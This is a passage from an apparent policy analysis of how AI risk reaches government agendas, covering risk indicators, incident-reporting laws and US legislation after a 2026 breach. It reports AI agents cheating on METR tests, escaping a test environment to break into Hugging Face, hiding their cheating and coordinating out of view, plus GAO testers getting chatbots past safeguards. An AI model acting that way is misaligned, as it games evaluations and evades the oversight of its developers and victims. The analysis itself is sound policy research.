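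Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested these critics' claim about competition for attention in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harm or as beneficial. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People in every group were already more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

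This is good evidence against crowding out in people's minds, at least in the short term. However, a person can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, while a congressional committee that holds a hearing on one subject can't use that time for another. Hilgartner and Bosk's argument was about limits like the committee's, which a survey experiment can't test.

Evidence from governments is mixed on whether attention to catastrophic risks crowds out attention to present harms. Biden's order dealt with both, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 and the chatbot law within about two weeks of each other. In Britain, however, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That looks like crowding out within one institution with a fixed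 staff. But ministers may have dropped bias because they disliked the subject, in which case discussion of catastrophe did not cause the change. Nobody seems to have measured whether legislatures spend less time on present harms when they spend more on catastrophic ones.

### What people count

Advocates of each definition need numbers, and most of the numbers about catastrophic risk come from private organisations.

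| Indicator | What it counts | Who produces it | Use by officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Arithmetic operations used to build a model | Developers | Sets which models the main laws cover |
| Capability tests | Tasks a model can complete | Developers and independent testers | Background for warnings and company safety decisions |
| Incident counts | Reported harms and near misses | Volunteers, journalists, researchers, now some governments | Attorneys general and legislators cite them |
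| Expert surveys | Opinions about the chance of disaster | Academics and research groups | Mostly quoted in argument |
| Government tests | Whether a model gives dangerous help or gets past controls | Public bodies, often with the developer's cooperation | Can lead directly to hearings |

Officials have written the crudest of these measures, training computation, into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training and any later adjustment. The heavier duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Developers can work out the computation before training starts, so they know which rules will apply. But computation is a poor guide to what a model can do, because engineers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. Like the European Union's 3 per cent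 deficit limit, the threshold is easy to apply but not very scientific. The law at least requires the state's Department of Technology to review its definitions every year.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, produces the best-known capability measure, the "time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* calls METR's graph of rising time horizons "Exhibit A" for the claim that AI is improving exponentially.

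METR first finds out how long skilled people take to do each of a large set of software tasks. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

P is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and k sets how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the hours measure how long a person would take. A model with an eight-hour horizon may take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person eight hours.

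In June 2026 METR tried to measure OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. METR (2026) reports that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

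| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The scoring matters so much because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take people 16 hours or more. If the model passes most of these, its success rate never falls to one half within the range of the tasks, and METR has to extend the curve far beyond its data. If METR leaves out the attempts that involved cheating, it has no results for several of the long tasks. That is why the second interval is so wide, with an upper end of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

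None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a copied hidden answer as a success exaggerates a model's ability, because copying doesn't show that the model can do the work. Counting cheating as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out discards evidence from the tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four doublings, which is a serious problem because people use the series mainly to estimate how fast AI capabilities double.

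METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and other test results, some of which OpenAI provided. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's post before publication, whereas the Census Bureau doesn't need a company's permission to publish the poverty rate. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions based on confidential information and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

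The cheating may be more informative about AI risk than the time horizon was, because it shows how the model behaves when breaking the rules would improve its score. But it is harder to interpret than most indicators, because a fall in detected cheating could mean either that models are behaving better or that the detection has stopped working. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the bad behaviour, and wrote that it might worry more if future models showed much less of it, since they could have learned to hide it.

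### Capability is not harm

A more capable model can do more damage, but whether it does depends on who can use it, what they want, which safeguards they face and how well potential victims are protected. American cars have more than doubled in power since 1980, while deaths per mile driven have fallen by more than half, because cars, roads and habits also changed in other ways. AI developers may or may not improve their safeguards in the same way. A test of software skills also has little to do with children's chatbot use or the cost of electricity, and provides only weak evidence about biological weapons.

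Capability measures are useful because, unlike a count of victims, they can change before anyone gets hurt. But nobody has established how a given rise in capability changes the chance of harm. Chemists could calculate roughly how much ozone a tonne of CFCs would destroy, whereas no comparable calculation converts an eleven-hour time horizon into an expected number of deaths.

Researchers have used expert judgement to bridge this gap, but experts' estimates vary widely. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, about 15 per cent of those they contacted. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a one in ten chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the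 median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting world events) put it at 0.38 per cent. These numbers show that many informed people take the danger seriously, but not which group is right. A change from one survey to the next may also come from different respondents or a different question.

### Why incident counts rise

Incident counts come closer to measuring actual harm. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on news reports, which people submit and editors review. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 per cent more than for 2023.

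That increase may mean that AI systems became more dangerous, but people also used them much more, journalists looked harder for stories, and more people knew the database existed. Better recording raised the English police figures for violent crime too, but AI has no equivalent of the national crime survey to check the trend against. Researchers also can't calculate an incident rate, because nobody has a good count of how often people use AI systems. The total includes incidents as different as a fake video of a politician, a wrongful arrest and a break-in by AI agents, so it can double even if the kind of incident that worries a particular official becomes no more common.

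It can even be unclear what counts as one incident. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), a report in a Paraguayan newspaper, describes how agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard between May and July 2026. Four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. A database could enter this as one incident or as thousands. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and that number also depends on what the people counting included. It covers only known incidents, and an AI company may be the only party that sees what its models do in its own tests.

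### A government test of chatbots

Government tests can measure risk before anything goes wrong. Under an executive order of June 2026, the White House has been developing a voluntary scheme to test the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, officials told companies that the scheme would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This leaves a large gap in testing for misuse, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves.

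Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. Its investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. In findings published on 18 November 2026, GAO concluded that all four could provide information that would help someone plan an attack, once investigators had got around their safeguards. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* quotes GAO as saying that the details were not new and many were already online, but AI had greatly shortened the work. GAO called AI misuse a growing risk to national and economic security.

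The companies replied that they had improved their safeguards since the tests in the spring. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, Anthropic also objected that GAO had not compared the results with what a person could find without AI. This is a serious limitation, because the risk that AI adds is the difference between what a person can find with it and without it. GAO told the companies that such a comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. OpenAI said that its newer model refused more of the same requests, but nobody outside the company has checked this. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO agreed it had run too few trials to get statistically significant results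 or rank the four platforms.

The test is therefore good evidence that a determined user could defeat the safeguards, but not of how much danger that adds. Hassan, who will become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027, responded by saying that one of the committee's first hearings would deal with AI risk and that the committee would give priority to legislation. In Knaggård's terms, she acted as a problem broker because she asked for the evidence and then used it to argue that the threat was "no longer theoretical". GAO made no recommendations, so the remedy is still undecided.

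### Making an official series

Governments could get better figures by making developers report incidents to them. Until recently, companies mostly decided what to disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others share information with each other about threats and vulnerabilities, but only on matters of national security and public safety. California, New York and the European Union now have laws that require reports to a public authority.

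| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Senate Bill 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in the act |
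| Status in late November 2026 | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August |

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. Two of its four categories require a death or injury, either because an outsider got hold of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or because the developer lost control of the model. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and the law defines catastrophic risk as a danger to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of property. The fourth requires no injury and applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

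A developer could argue that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face falls outside all four because nobody was hurt and it happened during a test, although lawyers could dispute whether the test was designed to provoke deception. In September 2026 Newsom told state agencies to work out how to extend reporting to a range of loss-of-control incidents, and Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that wider reporting was among the recommendations he published on 18 November. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI also wants the law to require monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that could breach another organisation's security.

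California's Office of Emergency Services runs a confidential reporting portal for developers and members of the public. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary every year. If the current definition applies, the first summary could contain few incidents or none, and opponents of regulation could cite it as evidence that there is no problem. If legislators widen the definition next year, the count will jump, and it will be hard to tell how much of the increase is real. They could avoid this by having the office publish both the narrow and the broad counts, as the Census Bureau does with its two measures of poverty.

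According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, New York's definitions are close to California's. The two states may therefore produce comparable figures. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has opened its own portal and that the 72 hours begin once a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, even if the developer is still investigating. The state can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* adds that the office in charge will publish a yearly summary of the reports it receives.

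European officials have had the most practice with incident reporting, which has already exposed an ambiguity in the law. The AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents", which it defines by harm to people's health, fundamental rights, critical infrastructure, property or the environment. Officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the European Commission about their summer incidents before the public knew. The Commission also confirmed in September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI after the German wiki case. But OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems case, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* notes that the act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require one. Herbosch (2026) argues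 in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about safety and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Without such checks, a rule that relies on self-reporting may produce the lowest numbers for the companies that look least carefully.

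Aviation has dealt with this difficulty for decades. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system to which American pilots and controllers report near misses and mistakes, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't fine people for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. It has received more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA warns users not to treat the totals as a measure of how often things go wrong, but investigators can use the reports to find hazards before they cause a crash. By contrast, most of the categories in California's current law apply only after someone has been hurt.

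## AI events and the policy that followed

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 caused no immediate harm, but it did more to put AI on governments' agendas than any AI accident had. Less than six months later, a Senate subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, how government should regulate his industry. That autumn the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held a series of private forums on AI for his colleagues. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later the British government opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most advanced models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

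### ChatGPT as a symbol

ChatGPT is a poor fit for Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Its release was sudden, and officials could try it on the same day as everyone else, but nobody could point to a harm, let alone one concentrated on a particular place or group. It fits Kingdon's looser definition better, as a symbol that caught on. People had been reading about progress in AI for years, and with ChatGPT they could see it for themselves by typing a question.

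Personal experience, another of Kingdon's categories, may also have played a part. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake AI pictures of himself and his dog. Reed also said Biden found more to worry about when he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is an AI.

Public concern about AI also rose after ChatGPT's release. The Pew Research Center regularly asks American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In December 2022, two weeks after the release, 38 per cent were more concerned than excited. By August 2023 the figure was 52 per cent, and it was still 50 per cent in mid-2025. Other possible causes of the rise include the much stronger model OpenAI released in March 2023 and prominent researchers' warnings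 about human extinction that spring.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) analysed opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Its preliminary findings suggest that the debate about AI became more concerned with risk, but that academics led it while politicians said relatively little. If so, AI was a public issue in Sweden without being high on the governmental agenda in Kingdon's sense.

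Groups that worried about advanced AI saw the moment as a policy window and worked hard to use it. Two years later, Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, judged that the window had been too small for their ambitions. They wanted rules on dangers that mostly did not exist yet, so they had to describe those dangers vividly to get attention. Some officials came to believe that AI-assisted biological weapons were imminent, and safety groups lost credibility when later evidence suggested the risk was still limited. Meanwhile, their opponents learned to work together. Leicht thought the best results were the new government institutes for testing AI, because hardly anyone had a reason to oppose them.

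| Result of the window | What is left of it in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Its threshold of 10^26 operations survives in the laws of California and New York. |
| US AI Safety Institute | The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. |
| UK AI Safety Institute | It still tests models, as the AI Security Institute. |
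| Bletchley summit | Other countries have held further summits, but the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris meeting in February 2025. |
| Rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act | The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. |
| California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required safety plans and a means of shutting models down | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He signed the narrower Senate Bill 53 a year later. |

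Leicht was right about the institutes, both of which outlasted the governments that founded them. He was too pessimistic about legislation, since California passed a weaker law within a year of his essay. The executive order was the easiest of these measures to get, but it was also the easiest to reverse because a president can cancel a predecessor's order.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability got out of the test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They accessed some internal data and credentials, apparently while looking for ways to cheat on the test. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

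The intrusion began around 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made it public on 16 July, when neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. According to the timeline summarised in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials it had found while investigating its own network. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the ten days from the start of the attack.

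| Birkland's criterion | Did the breach meet it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Most of the intrusion took place over one weekend. Hugging Face noted, however, that the industry had been forecasting an attack of this kind. |
| Rare | In July, yes | Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. AI companies disclosed more incidents over the following weeks. |
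| Harmful, or suggests greater harm | Mainly the second | Nobody was hurt, and the known losses were small. |
| Concentrated on a place or community | Partly | The breach directly affected one company and its users. The danger it suggested extends to anyone with a networked computer. |
| Officials and the public learn of it together | Mostly | Most people learned of the breach on 16 July and of OpenAI's part in it on 21 July. Hugging Face had already told law enforcement, and European officials say that OpenAI told them about its incidents before the public knew. |

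The breach therefore qualifies as a potential focusing event, though it only weakly meets the harm criterion. Between 16 and 20 July, the attacker was unknown and the breach was a story for people who follow computer security. On 21 July, one of the best-known companies in the world was identified as the culprit, and two days later members of Congress introduced a bill in response. This sequence suggests that blame also matters, though Birkland's criteria don't include it.

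The parties also disagreed about how surprising the breach was. DeLeo and colleagues observe that calling a disaster unforeseeable helps the people responsible for it. OpenAI accurately called the breach "unprecedented", but a company can foresee an event that has never happened before. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, one of the models was running without the standard safety filters. OpenAI had switched the filters off to measure how much damage the model could do, so it at least knew that it was testing something dangerous.

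### Attention

Attention to a disaster usually fades within weeks, but the details of this one came out in stages. On 23 July Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided reporters' questions about the breach, and Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) appeared the next day. At a security conference on 5 August, OpenAI described how the agents had cooperated. On 26 August it published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published 91 pages of their own. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

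Congress held its main hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", on 30 September, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its role. Altman declined an invitation to testify. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, was reported on 10 September to be opening an investigation. His letter to Altman asked 16 questions and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless". LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that Hawley wanted the answers by 1 October. The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California. The group sought an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers, but no damages. OpenAI said the case was without merit.

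Also on 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI laboratories. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

The oil companies mostly kept away from Congress after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, but OpenAI tried to influence the legislative response to the breach. Altman avoided the one hearing at which senators could have questioned him about it, but OpenAI had written to a number of congressional offices on 9 September asking for an AI safety law. It also said publicly that it wanted mandatory national requirements.

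By the end of November, a group of House members had formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which two Democrats and a Republican will lead. Its goals include quickly investigating AI malfunctions and advising Congress on how to respond. If it works, members will rely less on the company involved for their first account of the next incident.

### How rivals read the breach

Senators and witnesses at Hawley's hearing agreed on the main facts but drew very different conclusions from them. Liu (2026) records at least four interpretations in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

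Some treated the breach as a computer security problem. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems, said that AI was mainly "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" rather than producing new kinds of attack. He described an attacker who used an AI system to try thousands of passwords at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. On this view, much of the remedy consists of ordinary measures, such as money and staff for small utilities and a clear federal contact during an attack.

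When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The staff used an open-weight Chinese model instead. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, concluded that defenders need broad access to AI. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with proposals to restrict capable models like those that had just attacked his company.

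Hawley saw the breach as a question of liability, which he put as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that victims might already be able to sue for negligence or under product liability law, but that the courts would take time to sort out confusing cases. Criminal law is harder to apply because it usually requires proof that a person intended the act. Ohm suggested strict liability when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure, which means the developer would pay for the harm regardless of what it intended or knew. Strict liability would avoid much of the argument that Stone's table describes, because the victim would not need to prove which cell the harm belongs in. Ohm's version would not have covered this breach unless a court counted Hugging Face as critical infrastructure.

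The important fact for the AI safety researchers was that nobody had told the agents to do any of this. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the break-in. He said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, and that the attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of this larger effort. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said models were becoming more capable faster than researchers were learning to monitor them. He told a senator that AI systems had already begun communicating in ways people can't follow 12 months earlier. He wanted independent evaluations throughout development, and rules to keep models' reasoning readable to people.

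Other senators worried mainly about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers faced two bad options. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned the premise, asking why a government that tightly controls the internet would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. That is a fair objection to the idea that China will impose no limits, but China could restrain its agents at home and still compete hard on capability.

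Most of these readings are compatible, since someone can favour better passwords, strict liability and independent evaluations at once. The main conflict is between slowing development and staying ahead of China. Birkland suggests that ambiguity helps a bill to pass, and that may apply here, since a senator who cares only about hackers and one who fears extinction could both vote for incident reporting.

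### Proposals

Members of Congress produced many bills in the months after the breach, and the later ones were generally stronger.

| Proposal | Date in 2026 | Sponsors | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Reps. Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Leading developers must be able to slow or shut down their models, and the homeland security secretary can order them to do it. |
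| FRONTIER Act | 23 July, revised in November | Reps. Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Federal rules for developers of the largest models. The original would have barred new state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but the revision would keep stricter ones. |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 3 September | Reps. Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) | A federal standards agency writes security standards for organisations that use AI agents. They would be voluntary for most of them. |
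| MONITOR Act | Early December | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Developers need a licence to release an advanced model. |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Early December | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies. Officials can block a release and limit how fast capabilities grow. |

Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, explains that the AI Kill Switch Act would apply to systems capable of "catastrophic harm". The homeland security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering a shutdown. Developers would also have to report incidents and keep the evidence. The power to shut systems down might not have helped much in July, because OpenAI did not know for more than a week that the agents it needed to stop were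 its own.

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill addresses that weakness more directly. Under its standards, organisations would keep an up-to-date inventory of their agents and tamper-proof records of what the agents do. Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that several technology companies support the bill, including the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Their support isn't surprising, as the bill would bind few companies and might create work for security firms. Sabin also observes that AI bills had made little progress in that session of Congress. In the same week, American officials were urging other G20 members to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation.

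By December the leading proposals went much further. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out that the SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER proposals would all set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They consider SAFE the strongest, partly because it would hold developers liable for unintended harm to outsiders. It is also the first to deal directly with AI systems that help build their successors, since CAISI could require companies to keep people meaningfully in charge of that work. But most of it would take effect only 18 months after passage. In early December it was the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, because Obernolte had not sponsored Trahan's revision.

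### Enacted change

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law setting safety rules for developers of advanced AI. Tam reported in *United States*, a lawyer's summary from late November, that none of the bipartisan proposals for audits, incident reports and shutdown powers had yet become law. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI in early December found no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain.

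Trump did sign one law that deals with AI, on 3 December. It speeds up federal permits for energy projects and infrastructure. Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, reports that the law requires new data centres to plan to pay for any extra electricity demand they create or build their own power supply. The law responds to voters' complaints about electricity bills, not to rogue agents. In March the White House had sent Congress a list of goals for AI legislation, including protecting children and holding down electricity costs. The data-centre rule is the part of that agenda that Congress has passed, with support from both parties.

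The White House responded to the worry about control with the accord of 29 September, which Trump signed with Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. The administration has since tried to give it some force through the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body that Trump set up in October, which has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. No statute requires this, but these companies have reasons to keep the president's goodwill.

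States have done more, though they did much of it before the breach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) names California, New York and Illinois as the states that have passed laws to oversee the most powerful models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, under a law its governor signed before the agents attacked Hugging Face. By early May, Connecticut's legislature had passed a broad AI law that includes protection for employees who report risks.

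On 9 September, after the breach, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, under which the state will designate independent bodies to assess new models by 2028, and Assembly Bill 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, before the breach, so it can't have prompted them, though it may have made them easier to sign.

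Colorado, by contrast, passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with one that relies mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version drops important requirements for safety and testing. Musk's company and the Justice Department had sued over the original law, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled.

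### The midterms and the polls

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report 56 seats to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. This is a change in the politics stream, and most of it probably has little to do with AI, because the president's party nearly always loses seats in midterm elections. But it will change who runs the committees and what they investigate.

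An NBC exit poll suggests that AI did matter to voters. Lau and colleagues report that more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, though they paraphrase the poll question rather than quote it. The figure also combines AI with data centres, so it doesn't separate people who fear losing control of AI from people who are angry about their electricity bills. Voters who care about an issue may also want opposite things, although few of these voters are likely to have wanted more data centres nearby.

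In the AP-NORC poll, conducted in September, 64 per cent of Americans said that AI had been developing "too fast". This is good evidence that most of the public was uneasy two months after the breach. A single poll can't show that the breach caused this unease, and Pew's figures suggest that much of it dates from 2023. The poll also followed a researcher's public resignation and weeks of argument about the speed of AI development, either of which could have affected the answers.

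The new majority has not agreed on how to organise its work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a special House committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea because they would lose some of their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee. These disputes could affect policy a good deal, because a new committee would need AI to remain a problem to justify its existence, while an existing one could move on when another issue comes up.

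Bills that Congress has not passed by early January lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. In the new Senate, Democrats will have 56 seats, short of the 60 votes that most bills need. Trump, who has objected to anything that might hold the industry back, can veto any bill that passes.

### The Nvidia scandal

By the end of October, another story was competing with the breach for attention. On the 29th, *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed had already been accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Huang acknowledged an affair, resigned on 12 November, and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. He told Congress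 he had not known that the woman might be an intelligence asset or that chips were going to China through her company.

The scandal drew attention to an old proposal to sell China fewer chips. Of three pending bills, one would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, one would help officials trace where chips end up, and one would restrict sales of the machines that make them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval the bills needed agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill. The bills had changed very little by then. They are not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

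The chip bills therefore came closer to enactment in five weeks than the AI safety bills had in more than four months. In Kingdon's terms, the chip bills were finished proposals with a scheduled window, and the scandal made the politics favourable. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. In December 2026, its chief executive faced hostile questions from both parties. The leading safety bills could not use the same opening because they had only just appeared or were still being revised.

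It is harder to say whether the scandal took attention away from AI safety, but it did take up Congress's time. Huang appeared before House and Senate panels in the same week, a House intelligence briefing was due the week after, and the commerce secretary was to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. Democrats also plan to investigate Nvidia and the administration's chip export decisions in January. But the SAFE draft and the MONITOR Act came out in the week of the Huang hearings, so the scandal did not stop work on them. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, used the scandal to argue for regulation, saying that Huang's conduct showed why Congress could not trust technology executives to police themselves. The scandal may have strengthened the general case for AI safety law while delaying the hearings that would work out its details.

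### How much did the breach cause?

The breach clearly caused some of what followed. Hawley's investigation and the California lawsuit are about it, and witnesses at the September hearing repeatedly brought it up. Its effect on bills is less certain. The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, but its central idea had been in California's Senate Bill 1047 two years earlier. The FRONTIER Act was introduced the same day, and its sponsors are very unlikely to have worked out a national system of rules in 48 hours. A count of bills introduced after 21 July would include both and so exaggerate the breach's effect.

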